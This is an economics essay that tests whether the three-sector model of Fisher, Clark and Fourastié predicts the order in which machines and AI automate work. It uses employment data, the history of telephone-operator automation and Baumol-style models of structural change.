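# The three-sector model as a forecast of what AI automates first

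## What the three-sector model says, and what it would have to say to forecast automation

The three-sector model is an economic theory of how employment shifts as a country grows richer. It divides work into a primary sector (farming, forestry and fishing), a secondary sector (manufacturing, mining and building) and a tertiary sector (trade, transport, services and everything else). According to the model, most people in a poor country farm. Employment then shifts to factories as the country industrialises, and to shops, offices, schools and hospitals as it becomes rich. Economists call this shift structural change. Three economists developed the model between 1933 and 1949: Allan Fisher, a New Zealander who taught at Otago; Colin Clark, an English statistician who had moved to Queensland; and Jean Fourastié, who worked on France's post-war economic plans.

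How much the three-sector model can forecast about automation depends on whose version one uses. Its three founders meant different things by "tertiary", and only Fourastié based the distinction on machines. The model can easily be told as a story in which tractors replaced farm workers, automatic machinery then replaced many factory workers, and people ended up doing the work machines could not. This story implies that artificial intelligence (AI) should automate farm and factory work first, and work in offices, classrooms and clinics last.

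### Three meanings of "tertiary"

Fisher's version began as an argument about the Depression. According to van Dijk (1987), in *The development of the service sector in Germany and the Netherlands*, Fisher told investors in a 1933 article that they expected too much from a recovery of farming and industry. As a society grows wealthier, the goods that meet its basic needs take up a smaller share of demand, and a second group of needs becomes more important. By the 1930s developed countries had largely satisfied that second group too, so investment had to go into things people were only beginning to want. Fisher's examples included travel, amusements, personal services, flowers, music, literature, science and philosophy.

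Fisher put flowers in the tertiary sector, although they come from farms, along with printing and several other modern branches of manufacturing. He sorted products mainly by how recently people had become rich enough to want them, rather than by the industry that supplied them. Services are more prominent in his 1935 book, *The Clash of Progress and Security*. Fuchs (1965), in *Reasons for the Relative Growth of Service Employment*, quotes a passage on the level of wealth at which "the provision of personal services becomes economically important" and at which an economy comes to depend on organising and educating human capacity. Even there, services matter because richer people want them, and the argument does not consider whether a machine could supply them.

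The usual shorthand leaves out the definition by wants. *The Farmer, the Blue-collar, and the Monk* (Gray, Grimaud and Le Bris, 2018) credits the division into agriculture, manufacturing and services to an article that Fisher published in 1939, and many economists use the three labels this way. The shorthand is more practical because a definition by wants shifts and statisticians cannot count new wants. Van Dijk repeats critics' objections that education and medical care are not only for the rich, that some foods are luxuries, and that what counts as a necessity varies with time and place.

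Fisher also did not think that labour would move by itself. *Changed Production* (Taranaki Daily News, 1935) reported his warning that people with interests in the older industries, and people hoping for large profits in new ventures, might resist the transfer of capital and labour into new fields. His version is closer to advice than to prediction, because it holds that the transfer ought to happen and that an economy that blocks it will be harmed by the delay.

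Clark (1940), in *The Conditions of Economic Progress*, turned the idea into categories that statisticians could count. He listed agriculture, forestry and fishing as primary, and manufacturing, mining and building as secondary. He defined tertiary production "by difference", as all other economic activity, chiefly distribution, transport, public administration and domestic service. The tertiary sector is therefore a remainder, and jobs such as ship's captain, tax inspector and housemaid have in common only that they fall outside the other two sectors.

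Clark used these categories to compare countries with one another and with their own past. He concluded that high average income always goes with a high share of workers in tertiary industries, and low income with a low tertiary share and a high primary one. Over time, the primary share falls and the tertiary share rises, while the secondary share climbs to a peak and then declines. He named the pattern Petty's Law, after Sir William Petty. In the seventeenth century, Petty had noticed that an English seaman could earn twelve shillings a week when a farm labourer earned four, and that a large part of the Dutch population worked in manufacture and commerce.

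Clark's 1940 text explains the growth of services largely by demand. Richer people want more services, and because services cannot be transported, workers inside the country have to supply them. The income elasticity of most staple foods, the percentage by which spending on them rises when income rises by one per cent, is very low even in fairly poor countries, and Clark called this the basic factor in the movement of labour off the land. Van Dijk instead attributes to Clark an explanation from productivity, meaning output per worker, in which machines released labour from farms and then from factories, and services absorbed it because they need many workers.

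Both halves of that explanation are about customers. A country can import wheat, but in 1940 it could hardly import a haircut or a school lesson. That is still true of haircuts, but less true of lessons and legal opinions delivered over the internet, and even less true if software on a distant server produces them.

Clark found evidence that productivity in services was improving in Britain, Germany and the United States, "though at a much slower rate" than in the primary and secondary industries. He treated this as an empirical finding, which later measurements could contradict.

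Fourastié defined the sectors by their speed of technical progress. His main statement of the theory, *Le Grand Espoir du XXe siècle* (1949), has no English translation, but ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, sets out the scheme. Activities with middling progress are primary (mostly farming), those with rapid progress are secondary (mostly industry), and those with little progress are tertiary (mostly services). In his best illustration, making four square metres of mirror, of the kind that hangs at Versailles, took the equivalent of 40,000 hours of unskilled labour in 1700, 6,500 in 1850, 550 in 1900 and 100 in 1950, so mirror-making is secondary. Cleaning the same mirror is tertiary, because it took about an hour both under Louis XIV and in 1950. Gray and colleagues make a similar, more modern comparison between light bulbs and haircuts. A French worker on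 an unskilled wage had to work six hours to buy a light bulb in 1912 and no more than twelve minutes in 2015, while a man's haircut took more than an hour's work to pay for in both years.

People can eat only so much, and Fourastié thought their demand for manufactured goods would reach a limit too, at something like two cars, three bathrooms and two telephones a head. He saw no such limit on demand for services. When productivity keeps rising in a sector where demand has reached its limit, the sector needs fewer workers every year. Those workers move into services, where productivity barely rises and demand keeps growing.

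Fourastié's reasons for thinking that productivity barely changes in the tertiary sector matter most for AI. *The causes of wealth* (1970), the English translation of a book he published in French in 1951, describes tertiary occupations as those of individual initiative, "unaffected by the determinism of the machine" and unsuited to the assembly line. He expected barbers to work in fifty years' time much as they had two centuries earlier, even with electric clippers, and he expected the same of lawyers, notaries and teachers, "at least in the near future".

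### Where the forecast goes round in a circle

Fourastié wrote that when a discovery makes assembly-line production possible in a tertiary activity, there has been technical progress, "and the occupation becomes secondary". By this definition, if software came to draft most contracts, contract drafting would move into the secondary sector, and only the legal work that lawyers still did by hand would remain tertiary. No result could therefore disprove a forecast that tertiary work will resist machines, because work stops counting as tertiary once it is automated.

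Van Dijk made the same complaint about a line of economists who treated low productivity as the mark of a service. By that definition, banks would have left the service sector once they automated, and laundries, a modern and growing trade between the wars, would never have belonged to it. He includes Clark among them, claiming that Clark had to count building as a service and transport as secondary because he used the productivity criterion. That does not fit the 1940 edition, where transport is tertiary, building is secondary and the tertiary sector is the remainder. Clark's categories have their faults, but an industry does not move between them when it automates.

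The work of the American economist Victor Fuchs has a milder version of the problem. In *The Growing Importance of Service Employment* (1968), Fuchs moved transport, communications and utilities from services to industry because they rely on heavy equipment and complex technology. Van Dijk objected that Fuchs had taken the dynamic branches out of the service sector and then tried to explain why its productivity was low. Fuchs had a partial answer, because he had checked and found that putting those industries back would not have changed his main conclusions much. Such a check is possible only if the list of industries does not depend on the outcome.

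Some of what Fourastié wrote can be tested despite the circularity. He named barbers, lawyers, notaries and teachers, and anyone can check what they do now. His claim that workers will gather wherever productivity grows slowly and demand has no ceiling is also testable, since it would be false if, for instance, people turned out to want ever more manufactured goods. But the definition can't be used to predict whether a task such as drafting contracts will be automated.

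A forecast of automation needs a list of activities fixed in advance and a reason why machines should take over some of them sooner than others. Clark had such a list but no theory of what machines can do, while Fourastié had a theory but did not keep his list fixed.

### Sectors, industries, occupations and tasks

A sector is also a large and awkward unit for forecasting automation. Clark warned that an occupation is the type of work a person does, whereas an industry is the trade of that person's employer, "which may be very different". On a count by industry, an accountant who works for a car maker belongs to the secondary sector, as the welders do, while an accountant who does identical work for an accountancy firm belongs to the tertiary sector. If the car maker closes its accounts department and buys the service from that firm, secondary employment falls and tertiary employment rises,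 though nobody's work need change. Companies do this on a significant scale. Van Dijk cites research by Jonathan Gershuny and Ian Miles, who found in 1983 that firms were passing activities to outside suppliers while managers and clerks made up a growing share of the remaining staff.

The sector boundaries are also unclear when work is classified by its product. Fuchs pointed out that a dentist who makes a false tooth delivers a tangible object, yet statisticians always class dentistry as a service. He also found it hard to draw a sharp line between a car assembly plant, which counts as industry, and a car repair shop, which usually counts as a service.

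An occupation is made up of tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can do. An accountant, for example, matches invoices to payments, prepares the yearly accounts, explains a cost overrun to a plant manager and answers the auditor's questions. A machine can take over one of these tasks without taking over the others.

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person did before. Displacement means that fewer people have jobs in an occupation or a sector as a result. An example from Fourastié shows the difference, although he did not use these terms. A factory worker in 1900 spent the day placing small pieces of copper on a table, one at a time and in a fixed position, for a machine to drill. By the 1950s newer machines placed the copper automatically, but the worker still changed a spool every quarter or half hour and stepped in when the machine jammed. Whether the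 factory needed fewer workers depended on how many machines one person could watch and how many drilled pieces customers wanted.

Fourastié's machines all repeat a fixed operation, so his test for tertiary work was whether a firm could bring in mass production and mechanical energy on a large scale. Most current AI consists of learned systems, whose behaviour developers fit to data or feedback instead of writing it out as rules. To match invoices, for example, a programmer could write a rule that pairs equal amounts and dates, or a developer could train a system on thousands of past matches, including messy ones, until it handles new cases acceptably. The learned system needs examples or some signal of when it has done well, but it does not need every case to be the same, and it uses no mechanical energy in Fourastié's sense. The fact that the assembly line never reached a kind of work is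 therefore weak evidence about whether a learned system will.

### Three claims, and what would count against each

Clark wrote in the introduction to his book that theories should be constantly tested against new facts and "those which prove wrong ruthlessly rejected". The three-sector model combines three different claims, which need to be tested separately because some could easily prove wrong while others hold up.

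**The sequence claim** is that machines take over primary work first, then secondary, then tertiary. This is the popular reading of the model, but it is the one least supported by the founders' own work. Fisher ordered the sectors by wants and Clark by employment, and Clark's evidence on machines does not support the sequence. He found that output per worker in primary industry had generally grown as fast as in manufacturing over sixty years. He also thought the gains from farm machinery were often illusory, and saw no economic case in most countries for replacing more horses. Fourastié ranked farming behind industry for technical progress. In his theory, labour leaves the land first because people's demand for food is satisfied before their demand for manufactured goods. When Gray and colleagues put the theory into equations and chose realistic values, demand for food reached its limit around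 1800 and demand for manufactured goods about 150 years later, and those two dates produce the order.

One could test the sequence claim by taking a fixed list of sectors, such as Clark's, and finding when a given kind of machine began to do a substantial share of the tasks in each. If it did so first in the tertiary sector, the claim fails for that technology, even if it holds for steam engines and tractors. Employment shares alone are not enough for this test, because they also depend on trade. Britain in Clark's day had remarkably few farmers partly because it imported about half its food.

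**The resistance claim**, which comes from Fourastié, is that machines affect tertiary work least and last. Clark made the weaker claim that service productivity grew slowly, and according to van Dijk he gave supermarkets as an example of how it could rise. Two kinds of observation would count against Fourastié's claim, provided that nobody redefines the sector afterwards. One is output per worker rising as fast in services as in manufacturing over a long period. The other is a machine doing the tasks that define an occupation on Fourastié's list, such as a teacher's explaining or a lawyer's drafting. An electric clipper would not count, because he had already allowed for barbers using better tools.

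The result could well be mixed. Barbers and insurance clerks share a sector only because Clark defined services as whatever the other two sectors left out. If machines did most of the clerk's work and none of the barber's, the claim that services resist automation would be true of some services and false of others, and the sector would be the wrong unit for the forecast.

**The reallocation claim** is that labour leaves sectors where productivity outruns demand and moves to sectors where demand grows with income. Clark states this explicitly, Fisher urged such reallocation as policy, and Fourastié's expectation that some 80 per cent of workers would end up in the tertiary sector rests on it. The claim concerns displacement and its consequences, so it cannot be used to infer which tasks a machine can do. Evidence against it would include a sector that kept its share of the workforce after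 years of productivity running far ahead of demand, or workers crowding into services even though rising incomes had not increased demand for them. Van Dijk describes something close to the second case in developing countries, where migrants from the countryside went straight into street trading and domestic service because factory jobs were scarce, though he also cites Yves Sabolo's reply that demand for schooling and medical care in those countries was real.

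The reallocation claim applies to the tertiary sector too. If learned systems raise an accountant's output faster than clients want more accounting, the claim implies that accountants will leave accountancy as labourers left farming. They would move to sectors where spending still rises quickly with income, which assumes that such sectors exist. Clark was not sure they always do. In the 1929 figures for the United States, the richest large economy he studied, income elasticity appeared to be below one for every use of income except savings, and he concluded that such an economy could stay in balance only with great difficulty.

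## What the employment record shows about the order of past automation

Over two centuries, workers in rich countries have left farming and ended up mostly in services, as the three-sector model predicts. The evidence that machines took over work in the same order is much weaker. Farms, factories and offices often mechanised in the same decades, and one of the largest automation projects of the twentieth century took place in American telephone exchanges, which are part of the service sector.

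### Two centuries of employment shares

According to figures that Clark collected, farming, forestry and fishing employed 72 per cent of American workers in 1820 and 54 per cent in 1870. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) puts agriculture's share at 40 per cent at the start of the twentieth century, about 3 per cent in 1970 and less than 2 per cent today. But during the Depression the share rose, from 23 per cent in 1929 to 25 per cent in 1935, because many unemployed people from the cities returned to the land to feed themselves, not because farm work had become harder to mechanise.

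In the United States, workers moved from farms into industry and services at the same time, rather than into factories first and services later, as in the popular version of the model. Fuchs estimated that industry's share of employment rose from 27 per cent in 1870 to 41 per cent in 1920, while the share of services rose from 26 to 35 per cent. Services overtook industry only after 1920. By 1965 they employed almost 55 per cent of workers, and Fuchs concluded that the United States had recently become the first country with more than half its employment in services. That date depends on how services are defined. Clark, unlike Fuchs, counted transport as tertiary, and had already put both Britain and the United States at 50 per cent by about 1930.

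The model's most distinctive prediction is that manufacturing's share of employment rises to a peak and then declines. Clark dated the peak for the whole secondary sector in seven countries: Britain and France in 1901, Switzerland in 1910, Canada in 1911, the United States and Japan in 1920, and Germany in 1925. The rise and decline did occur, but several of these dates were wrong or at least unreliable.

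In the United States, manufacturing employed 22.8 per cent of workers in 1929 and 27.1 per cent in 1956, by Fuchs's count. Clark had mistaken the slack years between the wars for the start of a permanent decline. In Germany, the secondary sector's share fell from 47 per cent in 1925 to 38.5 per cent in 1933 if the unemployed are left out, but only to 45.3 per cent if they are included, so most of the fall was a slump in factory work. In France, whether industry's share was still rising in 1921 depends on who counts as a worker. It was rising if domestic servants, fishermen and the armed forces are left out. In Britain, industry's share peaked in 1871, fell for twenty years and rose to a second peak in 1901. A building boom was the main reason for the second rise.

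Japan is the clearest case where the model's forecast fails. Mining, manufacturing and building employed about 22 per cent of its workers in 1920, the supposed peak. In 2023, after Japan had industrialised much further and then lost many of its factory jobs, they still employed 23.7 per cent.

The decline did come in the end, as the employment shares for 2023 show. Industry here means mining, manufacturing, building and utilities.

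| Country | Clark's peak year for the secondary share | Agriculture, 2023 (%) | Industry, 2023 (%) | Services, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1901 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 81.2 |
| France | 1901 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 78.2 |
| Switzerland | 1910 | 1.9 | 19.9 | 78.2 |
| Canada | 1911 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 79.5 |
| United States | 1920 | 1.6 | 19.3 | 79.1 |
| Japan | 1920 | 3.0 | 23.7 | 73.3 |
| Germany | 1925 | 1.2 | 26.5 | 72.3 |

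The model got the direction right but the timing badly wrong, even when the person who knew the figures best applied it. Someone who relied on it in 1940 would have concluded that manufacturing's share of American employment had peaked, shortly before that share rose by more than four percentage points.

Countries that industrialised later have not repeated the pattern at the same scale. The economist Dani Rodrik's 2016 paper "Premature Deindustrialization" found that manufacturing's share of employment now peaks at a lower level than it did in the early industrialisers, and while countries are still much poorer. In 2023 agriculture employed 8.2 per cent of Brazil's workers and industry 20.2 per cent. When agriculture employed about the same share of American workers, in 1956, mining, manufacturing and building employed about 34 per cent. In Kenya almost a third of workers still farm, but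 52 per cent work in services and 16 per cent in industry.

Rodrik attributed the change to both trade and labour-saving technology in manufacturing, and found that Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods had largely escaped it. The role of technology complicates the claim that automation moves from primary to secondary work. A new factory in a poor country can install machines developed for rich countries, while farmers nearby still work mostly by hand. In such a country, machines take over secondary work before primary work.

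### Did machines arrive in the same order?

The best evidence for the sequence claim comes from patents. *The Structural Transformation of Innovation* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2025) traces American innovation by sector, using patents since the 1850s and data on research spending and productivity growth since the Second World War. It finds that innovation moved from agriculture to manufacturing and, more recently, to services. This is the order the sequence claim predicts, and the evidence doesn't depend on counting workers.

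Patents record when people invented things, though, and adoption can come much later. Deming and colleagues recount that inventors built steam-powered threshing machines in the early 1800s, but farmers only began threshing with steam in the 1860s. The engines raised output per thresher more than a hundredfold, yet adoption took another half-century. Tractors completed the mechanisation of American farming only in the late 1910s and early 1920s, when about half of the country's factory capacity had electric power and AT&T was starting to replace its telephone operators with machines. The three sectors therefore overlapped heavily in when they adopted machines, with much farm work mechanising alongside factories and some office work.

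The patent study also counts against the claim that services resist automation. Comin and colleagues expect services to become increasingly driven by innovation, and they suggest that productivity growth in the whole economy may recover as a result. If they are right, automation reached services last, but services are not immune to it.

Clark found that productivity in farming and manufacturing had kept pace over about sixty years, so the figures do not show farming finishing its gains before manufacturing began. In American manufacturing, output per worker-hour rose three and a half times between 1870 and 1937. Farming kept up partly through machinery and partly through biology, for instance cows that gave more milk. Productivity figures should therefore be used carefully as a measure of automation, since higher milk yields raise output per farm worker without a machine taking over any of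 the worker's tasks.

More recent figures also don't fit a simple ranking. According to Deming and colleagues, output per hour in American manufacturing grew faster than in the economy as a whole from 1970 to the early 2000s, but no faster in the 1950s and 1960s or since 2010. Fourastié's picture of fast productivity growth in industry and slow growth in services therefore fits about half of the post-war period. This test is rough, because the rest of the economy includes mining and construction as well as services.

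### The telephone operators

Telephone operators are the strongest counterexample to the sequence claim, partly because the evidence on them is so good. In most studies of automation it is hard to tell which machine replaced which workers, but in this case a single machine took over a single task, one city at a time, on known dates.

Before automation, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call every existing one. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that operators made up about 2 per cent of working women in the United States in 1920, and about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women, the group from which AT&T hired. By the early 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators were around half of its workforce.

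Automatic exchanges let customers connect their own calls without a telephone operator. Each turn of the dial on a customer's telephone sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of switches at the exchange until the two telephones were connected. In the 1910s AT&T's engineers projected that the equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. The equipment took over the occupation's main task, but people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which called for more experienced staff.

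Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when each city switched to dial telephone service. They compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell at once, by 50 to 80 per cent according to their summary, and did not recover.

*When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora 2026) re-analyses the data and finds a smaller fall in operator jobs. The comparison assumes that the two groups of cities would otherwise have followed similar paths, but operator jobs were already growing faster in the cities that were about to switch. The original statistical controls hid much of this difference because Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for each city's population in the same census year as the outcome, and a growing city gains both people and operators.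 With population and employment from 1910 as controls instead, the average fall is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 per cent. The original controls give 0.62, or about 46 per cent, which is also below the published range, probably because Feigenbaum and Gross read logarithmic changes as percentages. The conclusion that dial service cut operator jobs survives under both sets of controls, but it is less secure with the 1910 controls. With those, it would hold only if any hidden difference in trends after the switch was at most 0.7 times the largest one seen before it, compared with 2.15 times with the original controls.

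Women who had been telephone operators in cities that automated their exchanges were less likely to be working ten years later than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. An official survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that, a year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 and another 33 had found jobs in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages.

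Younger women entering the labour market fared better. Their overall employment rate did not fall, because typing and secretarial jobs grew, as did lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

Telephone exchanges, typing pools and restaurants all belong to the tertiary sector in Clark's scheme, so a woman who became a typist because the exchange no longer hired operators did not change the sector totals. A table of sector shares would therefore show none of this automation, although the share of working women it affected was about as large as the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff.

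The telephone case also shows why it is difficult to forecast the order of automation, even for one task. The technology dates from the 1880s, but AT&T adopted it only in the late 1910s, and the last exchange changed over in 1978. Dial service covered 32 per cent of telephones in AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) attribute the delay to how much of AT&T's business depended on the operators. The company had to redesign equipment, telephone numbers and directories around the machine. City size mattered too, and AT&T's engineers at first recommended dial service only for large cities with several exchanges. Tractors could therefore have reached the farms near a small town years before dial service reached its exchange, while in a large city the order could have been the opposite.

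Like telephone operators, lift operators lost their main task to a machine. Secretarial work, which had taken in women who might otherwise have become telephone operators, later shrank too. Deming and colleagues find that secretaries and administrative assistants, together with back-office jobs such as billing, have fallen by more than half as a share of American employment since 1990. Meanwhile much farm and building work, such as picking fruit and laying bricks, stayed manual. According to Fuchs, building employed 5.0 per cent of American workers in 1929 and 5.6 per cent in 1965. Over the same years transport, which Clark classed as a tertiary industry, fell from 6.6 to 3.5 per cent. Some of that fall must reflect people driving their own cars, which moves the work from paid staff to customers without automating it.

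### Did workers move, or did their jobs get a new label?

Outsourcing also appears in the sector figures as a move from manufacturing to services, even when nobody's work changes, as with the car maker's accounts department. If outsourcing accounted for most of the shift to services, we could learn little from the historical record about what people do at work.

Duernecker and Herrendorf (2022), in *Structural Transformation of Occupation Employment*, sorted workers by occupation, which doesn't change when a job is outsourced. They used 182 censuses from 67 countries and split occupations into two groups. Workers in goods occupations, such as farmers, miners and machine operators, make or process something tangible. Service occupations include all other workers, such as cleaners, clerks, managers and teachers.

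If outsourcing explained the shift to services, service occupations would make up a steady share of all jobs as countries grew richer, and a shrinking share of jobs in the goods sector. In the employment record, both shares rose.

| Income per head (1990 international dollars) | Service occupations, share of all jobs (%) | Service occupations, share of jobs in the goods sector (%) |
|---|---|---|
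| 1,000 | 22.9 | 2.7 |
| 15,000 | 63.4 | 26.5 |
| 30,000 | 83.7 | 57.9 |

The American record shows the same trend. Goods occupations fell from 87.5 per cent of employment in 1850 to 49 per cent in 1950 and 23 per cent in 2000. Some of the classifications are odd, such as counting laundry workers and bus drivers under goods, but reclassifying 25 such occupations changed the levels by only a few points and did not change the trend. Outsourcing also occurred, and although the study cannot establish how much it contributed, it was clearly not the main cause.

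The last column shows that in the richest countries, more than half of the people employed in farming, mining, manufacturing, building and utilities have service occupations. This matters for forecasting automation by sector, because a machine that drafts letters or checks invoices would automate much of the work in the secondary sector without automating any production-line work.

The study does not answer an objection that Peter Bauer and Basil Yamey raised in the *Economic Journal* in 1951. They had studied trade in West Africa, where many people recorded as farmers also traded, carried goods or did other work on the side. A census that gives each person one occupation misses this tertiary work. As the economy grows and people specialise, some part-time traders become full-time traders, so part of the recorded shift to services is a change in how people divide their time. Sorting workers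 by occupation instead of by industry does not help, because each person still gets a single label.

Clark's own notes show that counting rules can change the employment figures a lot, though it is hard to say how much this matters. French and German censuses counted practically every woman in a peasant family as a farm worker, while the American and Danish ones counted only women who earned wages. Clark left out unpaid women in farm families where he could, which made the countries easier to compare but removed a large amount of real work from the record. The problem is smallest for the later American figures, since by 1950 most people had one main job, and largest for the poor countries at the start of the curve. It casts doubt on the size of the early shift out of farming but has little bearing on whether clerks replaced machinists in rich countries after the war.

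### How forecasts made with the scheme turned out

Forecasts of broad employment shares have done quite well. Duernecker and Herrendorf tested their model by forecasting the American economy over seven periods between 1972 and 2014, using only data from before each period. The model assumes that technical progress is faster in goods occupations than in service occupations, and that this gap stays constant. They compared its forecasts with those the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had published at the time. For 1982 to 1995, for example, the Bureau expected goods occupations' share of employment to fall by 1.5 percentage points, and the model predicted a fall of 6.7 points. The share actually fell by 5.3 points.

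The model's forecasts were closer than the Bureau's in five of the seven periods for occupations and six of the seven for sectors. The Bureau did better on occupations in the two periods that covered the 1990s, when the model predicted far too large a decline. The comparison somewhat favors the model because the economists who designed it in 2022, unlike the Bureau's forecasters, already knew that the shift to services had continued. The results are still decent evidence that the reallocation claim can forecast how many people will work with goods and how many will not over ten or fifteen years. But because the model has only two groups of occupations, it cannot predict which services machines will take over.

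The sociologists Foote and Hatt tried to forecast at that finer level in *Social Mobility and Economic Advancement* (1953). They admired Clark's work but thought his tertiary sector was too mixed to be useful, so they split it into three. "Tertiary" now meant work that households had once done for themselves, such as cooking, laundry, haircuts and repairs. "Quaternary" covered transport, commerce, communication, finance and administration, which coordinate everyone else's work. "Quinary" covered medical care, education, research and recreation, which develop people's abilities.

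Unlike most users of the scheme, they made specific predictions about machines. They expected office machinery to cut clerical work and self-service to cut retail jobs, while the professions kept growing. Seventy years later, those predictions have fared as follows.

| Forecast in 1953 | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Clerical and administrative jobs are near their peak and may start to fall as a share of employment within the decade | Wrong on timing. Deming and colleagues find rapid growth from 1940 to 1970; the large fall in secretarial and back-office jobs came after 1990 |
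| Packaging and self-service are rapidly reducing jobs in retail selling | Wrong for decades. Retail trade kept 13.7 per cent of employment in both 1956 and 1965, by Fuchs's count; retail sales jobs fell by a quarter in the decade to 2023 |
| Transport had probably reached its peak share by 1940 | Broadly right. Fuchs has the share falling from 5.3 per cent in 1947 to 3.5 per cent in 1965 |
| Professional jobs will grow faster and faster | Right on direction. Professional jobs, including managers, grew from under 10 per cent of employment in 1880 to about 45 per cent in 2024, with especially rapid growth in the past 50 years |

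The two failures have the same cause. Foote and Hatt were right that machines could do routine office work and that customers could serve themselves, but they assumed that employment would soon fall as a result. Instead, firms wanted much more paperwork as it became cheaper to produce, and shops sold much more. Their own paper included a warning in its account of how Henry Ford used to dismiss large numbers of clerical workers, then hire them all back, and more, within a few weeks. Self-service may also have removed sales assistants from shops while adding shelf-stackers and cashiers, a change that cannot be seen in the industry figures.

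Writers who split services into three groups also made errors, but smaller ones than those that came from treating services as one block. The groups differed in the way these writers said, with offices more open to machines than hospitals and schools. To find this difference, they had to look at what people in each group did, because they could not work it out from the name of the sector.

Fourastié's record is more uneven. He believed that tertiary work could not be organised like a factory, but telephone exchanges were already a counterexample when he published his main book in 1949. He could have replied that telephone operation had become secondary work, but that defence would make his belief impossible to test, as the first section explained. He was more accurate about the specific jobs he named. Barbers still cut hair by hand, and lawyers and teachers worked much as he expected for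 decades.

His forecast for employment, by contrast, was accurate. He expected about 80 per cent of workers to end up in the tertiary sector, and in 2023 services employed 78 per cent in France, 79 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in Britain. These figures use categories closer to Clark's than to his own, so the match is partly luck. The forecast also didn't depend on his being right about machines, because new service jobs could replace those lost to automation. When dial telephones eliminated operators' jobs, for example, young women found work in offices and restaurants, and the share of people in services did not fall.

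## Models that explain why labour moves between sectors

Most economic models of labour reallocation combine two effects. In the price effect, automation makes a sector's output cheaper, and the number of people the sector then employs depends on how much more of that output customers buy. In the income effect, automation makes people richer by letting their wages buy more, and richer people divide their spending differently. A single machine causes both effects at once, so economists need a model and a lot of data to work out how much each contributes.

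### The price effect

The economist William Baumol described the price effect in 1967. He divided the economy into a progressive sector, which uses new technology, and a stagnant one, which uses only labour. His best-known example of stagnant work is the string quartet, which needs as many players for as many minutes as it did in Mozart's time. The players' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Baumol expected costs in the stagnant sector to rise without limit and labour to move there. Economists now call this rise in costs Baumol's cost disease.

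Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, worked out when this happens. Their model has any number of sectors, which differ only in how fast their productivity grows, and workers can move freely between them, so wages are the same everywhere. For two sectors i and j that serve only consumers, the numbers of workers follow a simple rule:

n_i / n_j = constant × (A_i / A_j)^(e − 1)

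Here n is the number of workers, A is productivity, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one product with the other when relative prices change.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 workers are in sector i and 60 in sector j, and a new machine makes sector i four times as productive. Since wages are equal in the two sectors, the price of i's output falls to a quarter of what it was relative to j's. If e, the elasticity of substitution between the two outputs, is 0.5, customers buy twice as much of i's output relative to j's (4 to the power of 0.5). Producing twice as much at four times the productivity takes half the workers, so the ratio of workers goes from 40:60 to 20:60, or 25 in sector i and 75 in sector j.

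| Elasticity of substitution (e) | Sales of i relative to j | Workers in i relative to j | Split of 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | Half | 25 to 75 |
| 1 | 4 times as high | Unchanged | 40 to 60 |
| 1.5 | 8 times as high | Double | 57 to 43 |

The same machine can shrink employment in one sector and expand it in another, depending entirely on customer demand. James Bessen's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: The Role of Demand* focuses on this dependence. Foote and Hatt's forecast about clerical jobs failed on this point.

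For whole sectors, e seems to be below one. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) estimates demand from data on 39 countries since the Second World War and from household surveys. It puts e at 0.57 in its main cross-country estimate and at about 0.3 for American households. When food gets cheaper, people don't give up seeing the doctor to eat more. Within a sector, though, buyers can often switch quite easily, for instance from a restaurant meal to a delivered one. An estimate of substitution between farming and services is therefore a poor guide to whether cheap contract drafting would shrink or expand the legal profession.

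With e below one, a sector's share of consumer-goods employment rises when its productivity grows more slowly than the spending-weighted average and falls when it grows faster. That average falls as spending moves to the slower sectors, which is enough to make manufacturing's share rise and then fall. Suppose productivity grows by 3 per cent a year in farming, 2 per cent in manufacturing and 1 per cent in services. While people spend 70 per cent of their money on food, 20 per cent on manufactures and 10 per cent on services, the average is 2.6 per cent, so manufacturing's share rises. Once the split is 10, 30 and 60, the average is 1.5 per cent and manufacturing's share falls, although its productivity still grows by 2 per cent a year.

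In Ngai and Pissarides's model, the economist has to supply a ranking of sectors by productivity growth, and this ranking determines which sector loses workers first. They report that ranking farming fastest and services slowest gives the broad pattern of employment that historians have found in rich countries since the nineteenth century. Fourastié had ranked industry ahead of farming.

Factories also make machines for other firms, and the rule above does not cover the workers who build them, whose number depends on how much the economy invests. In the model's very long run, everyone who produces for consumers ends up in the sector with the slowest productivity growth, but a steady share of workers keeps making capital goods. A country that spent a growing part of its income on data centres and robots would therefore keep more people in manufacturing than the price effect alone would produce.

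Better machinery can also move labour between sectors even if it isn't designed for any particular one. In the model of Comin and colleagues, sectors differ in how much capital they use. When capital becomes cheaper relative to wages, prices fall most in the sectors that rely on it most, and if e is below one, those sectors lose workers relative to the others.

### Activities that improve only in part

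Baumol's two sectors leave out activities that combine fast-improving and stagnant work. In a 1985 paper, Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff called an activity "asymptotically stagnant" if it uses both kinds of input in more or less fixed proportions. Such an activity improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly, until it is almost as stagnant as its slowest-improving part.

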